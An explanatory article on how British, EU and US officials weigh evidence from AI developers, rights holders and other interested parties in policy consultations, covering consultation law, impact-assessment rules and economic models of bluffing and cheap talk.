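# How governments weigh self-interested industry evidence in AI policy consultations

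## Why officials depend on evidence from the companies they may regulate

Governments usually ask for evidence before they write rules for artificial intelligence. Anyone may answer, but the most detailed answers tend to come from companies that build AI models, trade bodies that speak for them, and publishers and record labels whose works the models learn from. All of these have money at stake, which makes them interested parties. Their evidence may well be true, and often nobody else could have supplied it, but it is also what they would like the government to believe. Officials have to decide how much weight to give it, usually within weeks and without seeing the companies' accounts.

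### How a consultation works

Companies usually give officials evidence through a consultation, a formal invitation by a public body to comment on a policy question or proposal. A consultation has roughly four stages. First, officials collect facts before settling on a plan, using a call for evidence in the UK and a request for information or an "advance notice of proposed rulemaking" in the US. Second, they publish a proposal and take comments until a deadline. Third, they read the comments and publish a response. Finally, a minister or an agency decides.

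In the American version, called notice and comment, an agency publishes a proposed rule and must consider public comments before it issues the final rule. Agencies generally allow 30 to 60 days for comments, and sometimes 180 days or more for complex rules, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013). The British government allowed ten weeks when it asked about AI training and copyright in the Intellectual Property Office's *Copyright and AI* (2024). Under the Cabinet Office's *Consultation Principles 2018* (2018), which have no legal force, a UK department should then publish its response within 12 weeks or explain the delay.

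The EU uses the term "call for evidence" slightly differently, to mean a short document describing a problem and possible solutions. Under the European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2023* (2023), a handbook for its officials, the call stays open for four weeks, or for 12 if it comes with a consultation questionnaire. Officials must then publish a factual summary of no more than five pages, normally within eight weeks, and later a longer "synopsis report" explaining how they used the contributions and why they rejected some suggestions. The Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook*, published in April 2026, promised more flexible consultation tools. According to the Commission's *Questions and Answers on the Communication*, it will now try to consult the public only once on each initiative, and may cut up to six weeks from the standard 12 when it also consults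 in other ways.

The British government warns its web editors in *Calls for evidence* that publishing a consultation as a "call for evidence" could have legal consequences.

People who answer a consultation often think they are voting. Colson and Geeson (2017), in *Better consultations, better evidence*, reported on 22 interviews arranged for the UK's medicines regulator, half of them with civil servants and most of the rest with companies, trade associations and patient advocates. The outsiders tended to see a consultation as a democratic exercise, sometimes close to a petition, in which who speaks matters more than what they say. The civil servants wanted evidence, and one response with new evidence could move them more than a hundred objections without any. The study was small and covered only one area of government, but official US advice is consistent with its findings. The Office of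 the Federal Register explains that US agencies may not base a final rule on the number of comments for and against. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tells the public in *Tips for Submitting Effective Comments* that one well-supported comment may carry more weight than a thousand form letters.

Counting the responses to a consultation would mean little, because respondents select themselves. But judging responses by their evidence rather than their number favours the side that holds the data, which in AI policy is very often the company that may be regulated.

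A consultation also differs from private lobbying, in which someone tries to persuade officials out of public view. Consultation respondents all see the same published questions, and rivals can often read and dispute each other's answers. In practice the two overlap. US agencies hold informal conversations with interested organisations before they propose anything, and the British civil servants whom Colson and Geeson studied wanted more early, informal contact because they thought it produced better proposals. They may be right, but critics can't correct claims made in closed meetings because they don't hear them. An article in Euronews (2026) argued for similar reasons that the European Commission should publish minutes of its stakeholder meetings and summaries of its targeted consultations.

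### What the companies know

Economists call it an information asymmetry when one side knows facts that the other cannot easily observe. The asymmetry between an AI company and an official is greatest on five subjects.

Developers hold the full list of their training data, the text, images and recordings from which a model learns, and outsiders can check only a little of it. Rights holders have complained to the British government that developers do not disclose which works they use or how they get them, which makes copyright hard to enforce. A novelist can ask a public chatbot to continue a page of her book. If it reproduces the page word for word, the training data very probably contained that text, but she learns almost nothing if it does not.

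Once a model is public, anyone can test it, so officials can check a company's claims about its capabilities by paying a laboratory to repeat the company's tests. But if a developer reports that a model still months from release gives novices no useful help in making a pathogen, officials have only the developer's own test results until it lets someone else test the model.

Officials can check only part of a company's estimate of what a rule would cost. If a developer says that documenting its training data would take 20 engineers a year, an official can look up what such engineers earn, but not whether the job needs 20 people or five, or whether the company already does most of the work for its own purposes.

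Companies' claims about their release plans are harder to check than they seem. Suppose a company announces that it will withhold a voice assistant from European users because of a new rule. A year later, anyone can see whether the assistant launched in Europe, but outsiders cannot tell whether the company had ever planned to launch it there that year, or whether the German version was not ready.

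Investment plans leave more traces, since a data centre needs land, planning permission and a great deal of electricity, and public records often show the applications. The company's ranking of possible sites and its reasons remain private. Yet the Intellectual Property Office stated in its copyright consultation that leading developers do not train their models in the UK because the law is unclear, and it gave no source alongside the claim. A company's records would show where it trains its models, but the reason is much harder to establish, because cheap power or a ready supply of chips would explain the same choice.

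On all five subjects, an outsider can sometimes find out what a company did, but hardly ever what it would have done under different rules, which is what policy analysts most need to know. Before a government acts, it normally prepares an impact assessment, an official analysis of the expected costs and benefits of the policy options compared with doing nothing. This comparison requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would happen without the policy. If a company already spends £2 million a year on safety tests, and a new rule would raise that to £2.3 million, the rule costs the company £300,000 a year. A submission that gives the cost as £2.3 million is misleading, even though the tests would cost that much. An official can correct it only if someone tells her about the existing £2 million, and the company holds that information.

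### The cost of listening and the cost of refusing

Officials would lose a lot of useful evidence if they protected themselves by discounting everything that interested parties send. Several of the civil servants in Colson and Geeson's study could point to a policy that had changed because of evidence in a consultation response. The most influential responses often came from trade associations, which generally sent the most evidence in a form that officials could use. But well-presented evidence can still be wrong, and an official who simply adopts the best-presented analysis lets whoever paid for it make the decision.

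Asking companies for proof is only a limited help. Civil servants told the researchers that they cannot use analysis they cannot verify, so they want methods, sources and sometimes raw data. These are often commercial secrets, and freedom-of-information law sometimes requires a department to publish what a company asked it to keep private. A company with an honest cost estimate may therefore decline to show how it reached the figure, and officials cannot distinguish it from a company that has no analysis to show.

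Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that governments should mostly leave AI to the general law of fraud, contract and negligence that courts already apply. In Dickinson's view, lawmakers cannot gather the scattered and fast-changing knowledge that detailed technology rules require, and the best-organised interests, here the large technology companies, can capture the lawmaking process. This approach would reduce how often officials need company evidence but would not remove the need, because leaving the law alone also has effects that somebody has to estimate. The British government had good reason to ask for evidence about the existing situation as well as the proposed changes in its copyright consultation, because developers and rights holders disagreed about what the existing law meant.

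Officials may trust false claims, but they can also be overwhelmed by true ones. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, used the term "information capture" for gaining control over a regulator's decisions through an excess of information and the cost of dealing with it. US agencies must by law consider the comments they receive, but nobody limits how much a participant may file, and participants pay none of the agency's costs of reading it. Appeal courts, by contrast, cap the length of briefs. Wagner argues that court rulings on regulation even encourage participants to send too much.

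As the file grows longer and more technical, it costs more to follow, and groups that have little money and must show donors a result start to drop out. The agency then loses the people who used to test the key facts and point out which issues mattered. Its staff are left with a lopsided record and with threats of lawsuits that come mainly from one side. The final rule can tilt toward that side even if staff don't give way on every point.

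Older theories attributed capture to officials' hopes of political contributions or a future job in the industry. Information capture can happen without those incentives, even when officials are determined to resist it and even when the company sending the documents does not intend it. Wagner based the argument on American pollution and toxic-chemical rules, so it fits some AI disputes better than others. The copyright dispute has well-funded organisations on both sides, and neither side is likely to drop out because of the volume of documents. A technical standard for testing models is closer to Wagner's cases, since few people outside the industry can follow the argument and fewer still have the resources to do so for years.

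### Fact, forecast and preference in one submission

The European Commission describes a consultation as a search for evidence in the form of "facts, views, opinions". That is a sensible list of things to collect. For deciding what to believe, an official has to pull them apart, because a single paragraph may contain a fact that she can check, a forecast that nobody can check yet, and a preference that no evidence will ever settle. Here is an invented submission from an imaginary AI developer:

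> We employ 310 people in the UK. We trained our latest model in the United States because UK copyright law is unclear. Publishing a summary of our training data would cost us £4 million in the first year. If this duty becomes law, British users will get our next model six months late. The government should put growth ahead of paperwork.

| What the developer states | Kind of statement | What an official can do with it |
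|---|---|---|
| It employs 310 people in the UK | Fact | Compare it with the company's published accounts |
| It trained its latest model in the US | Fact | Ask for records, since outsiders can rarely confirm it |
| It did so because UK law is unclear | Fact about a motive, resting on a counterfactual | Ask what else differed between the two countries, such as power prices |
| A summary would cost £4 million | Forecast | Ask for the staff numbers, hours and wages behind it |
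| The next model will come six months late | Forecast about its own conduct | Ask for the release plan that existed before the proposal |
| Growth should come before paperwork | Preference | Pass it to the minister as a view |

The word "because" in that paragraph joins a location, which records would prove, to an explanation, which they might not, and a hurried reader will accept both together. The forecast of a six-month delay has a different problem, since the company controls whether it comes true. Calling the document "paperwork" also expresses a preference, though it reads as a description. An author who wants to know whether the developer copied her books would use a different word.

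Sorting the sentences shows the official what sort of question to ask next, although it does not show which sentences are true. It also stops the official from trusting a forecast just because it appears beside a checkable fact. The headcount of 310 may be exactly right, but that is no reason to believe the £4 million forecast.

Evidence from other interested parties deserves the same scrutiny as evidence from AI developers. Rights holders want control over their works and payment for their use, and they too have private knowledge, such as what their licences sell for. Cloud providers rent out the computers on which developers train and run models, so they gain when more of that work happens in their data centres. Campaign groups may have nothing to sell, but they need members and donors. Wagner observes that such groups struggle to take part when they cannot present an issue as a risk that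 donors recognise. They therefore have a reason to emphasise the most frightening version of a problem. If an authors' association wrote that its members lost £30 million last year because AI companies copied their books, an official could check the fall in income against royalty statements, but would still have to ask what the members would have earned without the copying.

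## What UK, EU and US rules require of the evidence

Officials in the UK, EU and US usually have to consider a company's submission, but no general rule requires them to trust it less because the company stands to gain. Their main duties are to consult fairly, reason from the evidence and keep a record that others can check. The three systems differ more in who can enforce these duties than in the duties themselves. British and American courts can strike down a decision that ignored the evidence, while most of the detailed EU duties are internal rules of the European Commission, which courts rarely enforce.

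### United Kingdom

The British law of fair consultation comes from *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning*, a 1985 case about school closures. The Supreme Court endorsed the case's principles, known as the Gunning principles, in 2014. They require a public body to consult while its proposal is at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow adequate time, and conscientiously take the answers into account before it decides. Courts hold the government to these principles even when it had no duty to consult.

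An official can consider consultation responses conscientiously without agreeing with them. If a developer writes that a transparency rule would cost it £4 million and shows no working, she may reject the figure, but she must not skip the submission on the grounds that developers always complain about costs. She should also record why she rejected the figure, since a judge would otherwise have little evidence of her reasons.

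The principles apply even when the government publishes only a preliminary document. In 2007 the High Court found the government's consultation on new nuclear power stations unlawful. Ministers had promised the fullest public consultation before changing policy, but the judge thought the document they published was closer to an issues paper, suited to an early stage of consultation. The government consulted again and reached the same decision in 2008. Cases like this help to explain why the government warns its web editors about the label "call for evidence".

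People who object to how the UK government handled evidence can ask for judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully. Judges examine the process and not the conclusion, according to *How a rigorous impact assessment and RPC scrutiny help to defend against legal challenge* (2026) by the Regulatory Policy Committee, which advises the government on the quality of its regulatory evidence. The paper describes three cases. In 2016, tobacco companies argued that the government could not prove that plain packaging would reduce smoking. The judge examined the surveys, focus groups and Australian data in detail before ruling for the government. Antique dealers lost a challenge to the ivory ban in 2019, although the court called some of the government's sources "highly anecdotal". Investment funds that owned freeholds lost their case in 2025.

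The government won all three cases, and in each the judge noted that the committee had rated the impact assessment "fit for purpose". The committee concludes that its scrutiny helps departments in court. That may be true, but the committee has an interest in that conclusion, and three wins cannot show whether the government would have lost without its approval.

Judges have also scrutinised conclusions more closely than the committee's summary suggests. In 2014 the government let people copy music they had bought, for their own use, and gave musicians no compensation. EU law then allowed this only if the harm to rights holders was minimal. Ministers decided that it was, reasoning that sellers already charged a little more for music that buyers could copy. Musicians' organisations sued, and in 2015 the High Court found that the consultation had been fair but quashed the regulations because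 the evidence did not support the conclusion about harm. A court might be more lenient now that the UK has left the EU, but rights holders would probably cite the judgment against a text and data mining exception, which would let developers copy protected works for AI training without permission.

Courts can also overturn a decision that relies on undisclosed evidence. In 2018 the High Court quashed a cut to criminal lawyers' legal aid fees, partly because the Lord Chancellor had relied on an analysis that the people consulted never saw. Confidential company evidence is therefore awkward to use, because if a policy depends on a developer's private cost model, critics can complain that they had no chance to respond to it.

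Most routine work on evidence happens under the UK government's *Better Regulation Framework* (2023), which departments still had to follow in 2026, according to the government's *Using the Better Regulation Framework*. The full procedure applies when a measure's direct effects would cost or save businesses more than £10 million a year. The department must first write an options assessment, which explains why the government needs to act, which options it considered (including ones without new regulation) and why it prefers one of them. This must be done before ministers agree to announce a preferred regulation, even in a consultation. Later the department writes a final impact assessment, with costs and benefits in money where possible, and lays it before Parliament with the legislation.

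Companies' own cost estimates can determine whether anyone outside the department checks them. Suppose a new duty would cost 40 developers £200,000 a year each, or £8 million in total. The department can then certify for itself that the measure is too small for outside scrutiny, unless it is part of a bill. If the developers persuade officials that the true figure is £300,000 each, the total rises to £12 million and the Regulatory Policy Committee must review the case.

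The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Membership* lists eight independent experts. The committee gives an options assessment a Green or Red rating, depending on how well the department has shown the need for action, considered alternatives and justified its choice. It grades the analysis of wider effects, including trade and investment, on a separate scale, and a department can get a Green rating overall even if that analysis is weak. Claims that AI companies will take their investment elsewhere belong mainly in that analysis, so the overall rating doesn't reliably show whether anyone has tested them.

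A Red rating from the UK's Regulatory Policy Committee does not stop a proposal. The department can do more work, or ask ministers to agree anyway as long as it tells them about the committee's concerns. Under the UK government's *Measures that require scrutiny by the Regulatory Policy Committee*, ministers can also agree that a measure is too urgent to wait, and the department then sends its assessment to the committee as soon as it can. Regulators that write their own rules are normally outside the framework.

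The committee's main influence comes earlier, when it sends drafts back. It rates more than 30% of impact assessments "not fit for purpose" when it first sees them and fewer than 5% by the final version, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Why the RPC matters because independent scrutiny improves UK regulation* (2026). Because these are the committee's own ratings, they are better evidence that departments respond to its criticism than that the resulting estimates are accurate. The committee reviews departments' reasoning and has no power to inspect companies' accounts.

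The Regulatory Policy Committee asks interested parties to send their evidence to the department first, but it will consider additional information, including consultation responses, when it decides whether an assessment is good enough. The timing makes this difficult for outsiders, because departments don't normally publish their options assessments and the committee's opinion normally appears only when the measure reaches Parliament. An authors' association answering a consultation may not know which industry figures the department relied on unless the department chose to publish them.

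Departments do the calculations using the Treasury's appraisal manual, currently *The Green Book (2026)*. Treasury guidance has long warned of optimism bias, the tendency of people planning a project to underestimate its cost and duration and overestimate its benefits. The standard correction is to raise the cost estimate by a percentage taken from similar past projects. Officials should be careful about applying this correction to industry submissions. Unlike a department promoting its own computer system, a company that opposes a rule has a reason to overstate the cost, and adding a percentage to its figure would make the error worse.

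Sensitivity tests are more useful here. The analyst changes one assumption at a time and checks whether the preferred option is still the best. If a rule would bring benefits of £30 million, and officials put its cost at £18 million while the industry puts it at £25 million, the benefits exceed the cost on either figure, so officials need not settle the dispute. If the industry's figure were £45 million, officials would have to find out whether the true cost was above or below £30 million, which analysts call the switching value.

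### European Union

The EU treaties require the European Commission, which proposes nearly all EU laws, to consult the people concerned. In the 2016 Interinstitutional Agreement on Better Law-Making with the European Parliament and the Council of national ministers, the Commission also agreed to assess the impact of initiatives that it expects to have significant economic, environmental or social effects, and to consult as widely as possible during the assessment. The Better Regulation Guidelines of November 2021 and the accompanying Toolbox, last updated in December 2025, contain the detailed instructions. Both were still on the Commission's *Better regulation* page in August 2026.

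*By Invitation Only*, a report by Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, quotes the Guidelines' basic rule on interested evidence. Officials should seek "a whole spectrum of views" to avoid skewed conclusions, a danger that the Guidelines call "regulatory capture". An official with 60 submissions from AI companies and two from everyone else should therefore seek more from everyone else, but the rule does not require her to give the companies' submissions less weight.

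The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, that its Better Regulation rules are policy tools and not binding law. In her *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025), the Ombudsman replied that an institution limits its own discretion when it publishes rules. She found maladministration in three sets of urgent proposals that had skipped impact assessments. In her *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026), she closed the cases that June and promised to monitor the Commission. The Ombudsman can criticise and recommend but cannot annul a law.

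The EU's Court of Justice can annul a law because of weaknesses in the evidence behind it, although it gives lawmakers broad discretion. In 2006 it annulled a reform of cotton subsidies because the EU institutions could not show that they had considered all the relevant facts. Their estimate of whether cotton would stay profitable had left out some labour costs. But in 2019 the Court upheld new firearms rules that had no impact assessment, because lawmakers had enough information from other sources. A missing assessment therefore does not by itself invalidate a law. Someone challenging an AI law would have a stronger case if they could identify a large, specific cost or benefit that nobody considered.

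The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a group of officials and outside experts, reviews draft impact assessments. Its opinion can be positive, positive with reservations or negative. A draft that gets a negative opinion normally goes back for more work, but the commissioners can still decide to go ahead after a second one.

Companies and campaign groups that lobby the EU institutions must join the Transparency Register to get certain kinds of access, such as meetings with commissioners. They declare whose interests they represent and roughly what they spend on lobbying, and can lose their place on the register if they break its code of conduct. Officials can use the register to find out who pays for a trade body, but not to judge whether its cost estimate is sound.

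The European Commission is now changing all of this. It announced in April 2026 that its new approach would take effect immediately and be phased in until it had revised the Guidelines and Toolbox. According to Kergueno and colleagues, the revision was still under way in October. The Commission plans to assess more proposals but focus each assessment on the most important effects. The Scrutiny Board will give full opinions on major proposals and only recommendations on "targeted" ones, which adjust existing law without changing its aims much. A proposal to trim reporting duties in the EU's AI Act might well count as targeted.

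The Commission follows a lighter procedure for urgent proposals. It will normally still issue a call for evidence, and will prepare an impact assessment where feasible. Its grounds for urgency include crises, legal deadlines and a "political context creating a need for urgent action", a phrase broad enough that it could cover almost any proposal a politician wants to move quickly. In exceptional cases, the commissioner responsible for better regulation can waive these steps. Officials must then publish an analysis of the problem and the proposal's main effects within three months.

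In February 2026 the Commission promised that this analysis would also summarise what stakeholders contributed. The European Ombudsman noted that the April list omitted this summary. People reading an urgent AI proposal might therefore be unable to see whose evidence the Commission used.

Critics of the revision think it makes skipping the evidence too easy. More than 60 organisations and academics sent the Commission an open letter, and the campaign group The Good Lobby (2026) has described the reply. The Commission said that it would carry out more assessments than before, that it was already assessing simplification packages of a kind it would once have exempted, and that shortcuts would remain strictly limited. The Good Lobby wants those promises in the rules, which is reasonable because a later commissioner can drop a promise in a letter more easily than a published rule. In September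 the European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and civil society, backed simpler rules but asked for stronger evidence and clearer safeguards (*Better regulation does not mean deregulation*, 2026).

The revision also leaves a large gap, because Parliament and the Council can rewrite a proposal and neither assesses the impact of its own changes. According to the European Commission, Parliament used to assess some of them but has stopped, and the Council never did. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were added this way. They were not in the Commission's 2021 proposal, so its impact assessment could not have covered them. A weak cost estimate from a company or publisher may therefore get less scrutiny in Parliament than at the Commission. The Commission wants all three institutions to use a common method for assessing substantial amendments, but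 the other two have to agree.

### United States

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires US agencies to consider comments on a proposed rule. An agency must also publish a statement of the rule's basis and purpose, and the courts expect it to answer significant comments, roughly those that would give it reason to change the rule if they were true. For example, an agency would need to give a proper answer to an engineer who showed that it had misread its own cost data.

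A US court can set aside an agency's rule as "arbitrary and capricious". The leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), began when the Reagan administration's road safety agency dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Carmakers planned to comply almost entirely with belts that drivers could detach, so the agency decided that the rule might save few lives. The Supreme Court held that the agency should have explained why it did not simply require airbags. It said that an agency acts arbitrarily if it ignores an important part of the problem or gives an explanation that runs counter to the evidence. Nobody disputed the carmakers' account of their plans, but the agency was wrong to treat those plans as fixed when a different rule would have changed them.

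The US Supreme Court applied the duty to answer comments strictly in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024). The Environmental Protection Agency had calculated the costs of an air-pollution plan by assuming that 23 states would take part. Commenters asked whether the calculation would still hold if some states dropped out. The Court suspended the plan because the agency had probably not answered them adequately.

This strictness gives companies with good lawyers a strong reason to file detailed objections, but an agency can answer an objection without changing the rule. Tran and colleagues cite research by Love on 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love thinks the agencies were building a record to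 defend in court. A long, respectful reply to an AI company is therefore weak evidence that the company got what it wanted.

US agencies must also show the public the main data behind a proposed rule, under appeals court decisions that began in the 1970s. So an agency that relies on a developer's confidential test results has the same difficulty as a British department that relies on a private cost model.

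Before an agency publishes a major rule, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs in the White House budget office reviews the rule's cost-benefit analysis. Circular A-4 describes the method for that analysis. The Biden administration rewrote the circular in November 2023, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke that version and reinstate the 2003 version. Both versions require a baseline and a comparison of alternatives. The 2003 version also requires a formal numerical analysis of uncertainty for rules with effects above $1 billion a year.

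Changing versions can alter which side's evidence looks stronger. Analysts discount future benefits, so a dollar next year counts for a little less than a dollar today. The 2023 version used a rate of 2% a year, and the 2003 version uses 3% and 7%. Preventing $100 million of harm in 30 years is worth about $55 million today at 2%, but only about $13 million at 7%. Companies pay most compliance costs early, so a high rate shrinks a safety rule's benefits much more than the costs its opponents report.

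The Information Quality Act, passed in 2000, requires agencies to maintain the quality of the information they publish and lets people affected by it ask for corrections. These standards don't cover a company's comment merely because an agency receives it, but they apply if the agency adopts the company's figures as its own. Enforcement is weak. In 2006 a federal appeals court rejected a case brought by salt producers who wanted the data behind the government's advice on salt, because the Act gave them no legal right to it.

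### Requests for information

AI consultations in the US usually take the form of requests for information, to which the strongest American duties do not apply. An agency that issues a request for information has not proposed a rule, so it has no statutory duty to answer significant comments. It also normally takes no final action that anyone could challenge in court.

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what to include in its AI Action Plan. It received more than 10,000 responses and published the plan in July without a document explaining how it had weighed them. Tran and colleagues collected comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and had to file freedom-of-information requests for 146 comments that were not public. They included only cases where the government had later produced a response, such as a report or guidance, because they took this as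 a sign of serious engagement.

A company can therefore respond to such a request by telling an agency that a safety rule would drive AI research abroad, and the agency can repeat this in a strategy without having to defend it. If the agency later proposes a binding rule based on that claim, it must publish its reasons and respond to objections. But if the agency decides not to propose a rule because of the claim, those stricter duties may never apply. British officials have a little less freedom. A genuine early call for evidence carries lighter duties than a consultation, but as the nuclear case shows, a court may not accept that label if ministers go straight from the questions to a decision.

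### Whether the sender's interest counts against the evidence

British departments are more likely to be criticised for talking to industry too little than for trusting its evidence too much. Under the UK government's framework, a lack of information showing that officials engaged informally with the affected sector is one sign that they have not properly considered alternatives to regulation, but there is no matching warning about relying on the sector's figures. The EU addresses self-interested evidence through wider consultation and disclosure of who is lobbying, while American courts look at what a comment contains.

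The closest thing to a rule against interested evidence is Executive Order 14303, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", which President Trump signed in May 2025. It lists nine marks of good science, including reproducibility, transparency, unbiased peer review and freedom from conflicts of interest. Read strictly, the last would count equally against a developer's safety test of its own model and a study of lost royalties funded by a record label. But the order also directs officials to weigh each piece of scientific evidence by its quality and relevance, so a conflict of interest does not exclude a study. It gives outsiders no right to sue, and agencies handle alleged violations themselves. The order is also little help with evidence that isn't scientific, such as a company's statement about where it will build its next data centre.

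Tobacco is the exception, because countries that have joined the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty must protect their health policies from the industry's commercial interests. In the British packaging case, the judge agreed that the government could give the companies' expert evidence little weight, but still relied heavily on its faults. Most of it had not been peer reviewed, it ignored or dismissed published research that contradicted it, and the experts had written it almost entirely without looking at the companies' internal documents.

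Governments have no such treaty for AI, and an official who discounted every developer's submission by, say, half would be taking a legal risk. In Britain she would struggle to show that she had considered the responses conscientiously, and in an American rulemaking she might fail to properly answer a significant comment. The risk is much lower if she turns the faults that the tobacco judge identified into questions for every respondent. She can ask a developer whether its internal forecasts match the costs in its submission, and ask a publisher whether its own sales records match the losses it reports.

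| | UK | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials must do with a submission | Consider it conscientiously before deciding | Consult widely and report how they used the contributions | In rulemaking, consider it and answer significant points; after a request for information, very little |
| Standard of evidence | Fair process and a conclusion that the evidence can support | Best available evidence, with an impact assessment for significant effects | Reasons that fit the record, with cost-benefit analysis for major rules |
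| Who checks | Regulatory Policy Committee, mainly above £10 million a year; courts | Regulatory Scrutiny Board; Ombudsman; Court of Justice | White House budget office; federal courts |
| What happens on breach | A court may quash the decision; ministers may override a Red rating | The Ombudsman may criticise; the Court seldom annuls | A court may set aside a rule; usually no remedy for a request for information |
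| Discount for the sender's interest | None | None; officials seek other views and lobbyists register | None automatic; the 2025 order lists conflicts of interest as a concern for science |
| Position in late 2026 | 2023 framework and 2026 Green Book in use | 2021 Guidelines and 2025 Toolbox under revision; April 2026 changes phasing in | 1946 Act in force; 2025 orders on science and on returning to the 2003 Circular A-4 |

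## When a self-interested claim should change an official's estimate

An official deciding whether to believe a claim in a company's submission should ask how much more likely the company would be to make it if it were true than if it were false. If the company would make the claim either way, her estimate should not change. The company's interest in the outcome doesn't settle whether to believe the claim, because honest and dishonest companies often want the same result.

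Suppose an AI developer writes to an official that it will leave the country if a new rule becomes law. This is a relocation claim, a statement that a policy will drive investment, staff or products elsewhere. Before she opened the letter, the official thought there was a 10% chance that the rule would make a firm like this one leave. Assume that firms that would leave always say so. Some firms that would stay also threaten to leave, because they hope to stop the rule.

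Imagine 100 such firms, ten of which would leave. All ten threaten to, and if 80% of the other 90 do too, that adds 72 bluffs. Only 10 of the 82 threats are genuine, so the letter should raise the official's estimate that the firm would leave from 10% to about 12%. But if bluffing would hurt a firm and only 10% of the staying firms try it, there are nine bluffs, 10 of the 19 threats are genuine, and the estimate should rise to about 53%.

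This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If *p* is the starting chance that the firm would leave and *b* is the share of staying firms that bluff, then:

> chance that a threatening firm would leave = *p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

The expected loss is the chance that the firm leaves multiplied by the damage if it does. Suppose its leaving would cost the country £200 million, and the rule would bring net benefits of £50 million if the firm stayed.

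| Share of staying firms that bluff | Chance that a threatening firm would leave | Expected loss | Is the £50 million rule still worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | £20 million | Yes |
| 80% | 12% | £24 million | Yes |
| 50% | 18% | £36 million | Yes |
| One third | 25% | £50 million | Break-even |
| 10% | 53% | £105 million | No |

The official's decision switches at a bluffing share of one third, so she only has to judge whether the true share is above or below that. She also needs a starting estimate from outside the letter, such as how often similar firms moved after similar rules. If the £200 million figure also comes from the company, she needs to examine that claim too.

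The assumption that firms always announce a real departure matters too. A company planning to move may keep quiet to avoid alarming its staff. If only 60% of the firms that were going to leave threatened to do so, and 80% of the firms that were going to stay made the same threat, a threat should lower her estimate from 10% to about 8%.

An official can rarely observe how many firms would bluff, but economists have worked out what makes bluffing more or less likely.

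### Would the company say it anyway?

Many statements in a consultation cost nothing to make and can't be checked. Economists call this cheap talk, and the standard model of it comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In the model, a sender knows a number, such as the cost of a rule. A receiver doesn't know it but has to make a decision that affects them both, and each side knows what the other wants. The paper proves that the sender will in effect report only a range that contains the number. The ranges generally get narrower, and the reports more useful, as the two sides' preferences get closer.

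Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, works through a simple model that can be applied to compliance costs. Suppose the official thinks a rule could cost a developer anything from nothing to £10 million a year, with every amount equally likely. She wants an accurate estimate, and the developer wants her estimate to be £1 million too high. If she believed exact figures, the developer would add £1 million to the true cost. She would expect that and subtract it, the developer would add more, and soon the figures would no longer be informative.

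The developer can still credibly report whether the cost is above or below £3 million. The official would then estimate £6.5 million if told it is above and £1.5 million if told it is below, the middle of each range. If the true cost is £2.9 million, the developer would like her to believe £3.9 million. That is closer to £1.5 million than to £6.5 million, so the developer has no reason to lie.

A developer that wanted an official's estimate to be only £200,000 too high could credibly tell her which of five ranges the true figure falls in. The lowest range would run from zero to £400,000 and the highest from £6.4 million to £10 million, so even a fairly trustworthy company's high figures are vaguer than its low ones. If the developer wanted her estimate to be at least £2.5 million too high, its reports would give her no information.

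A developer that wants the rule dropped no matter what the rule costs is an extreme case. Wolitzky notes that cheap talk cannot inform a yes-or-no decision when the sender always wants the same answer. An unsupported threat to leave is close to this case, because the developer gains from making the threat whether or not it would leave.

Even a company that opposes every rule may give useful answers about how two rules compare. Wolitzky describes an example by the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two products and the buyer will take at most one. The seller doesn't care which one the buyer takes, so he can honestly say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from a half to two-thirds. An official could similarly ask a developer which of two reporting duties would cost it more. This works best if the duties would protect the public equally well, because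 otherwise the developer might exaggerate the cost of the stricter one. Wolitzky warns that such results may not hold if the party giving the advice even slightly prefers one option for its own reasons.

### Does the claim go against the speaker's interest?

When an organization wants an official's estimate to be high, she can usually believe it if it reports the lowest possible value. If a developer that opposes a transparency rule admits that compliance would cost it almost nothing, she can give that admission a lot of weight, because a developer with high costs would rarely make it. She can also give a lot of weight to a record label that wants compensation but reports that its income has risen since AI music tools appeared.

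A speaker's interest can be hard to work out. A large developer may welcome an expensive licensing system, apparently against its own interest, because the expense would hurt its smaller rivals more. A company that warns that its own model is dangerous may also be advertising how capable the model is. A trade body may concede a small point to make its larger claims more believable. The official can accept the concession without trusting the rest of the submission more.

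### Can anyone check it?

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that, apart from cheap-talk models, most models of communication assume that people can withhold information but cannot lie about it, because someone can verify what they say.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller whose boxes each hold between 0 and 100 apples. Buyers can count the apples after buying, so he cannot get away with a lie, but he can say as little as he likes. If he says that a box contains "at least six", buyers should conclude that it contains exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, they should assume that the box is empty. He therefore does best to state the full number.

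In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result and suggested that it could apply to a regulated firm trying to influence a regulator. The official assumes that the firm withholds data only when they are very unfavourable. A firm that expects this will disclose everything. The official doesn't need the power to punish silence, as long as the firm knows what she will infer from it.

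This argument depends on strong assumptions. The official has to be able to check claims without expense or effort, and she has to know when the company is holding something back. In effect, Milgrom assumes that the official can verify a company's statement that "I have reported everything I know". With AI, the company may be silent because it never measured what she is asking about.

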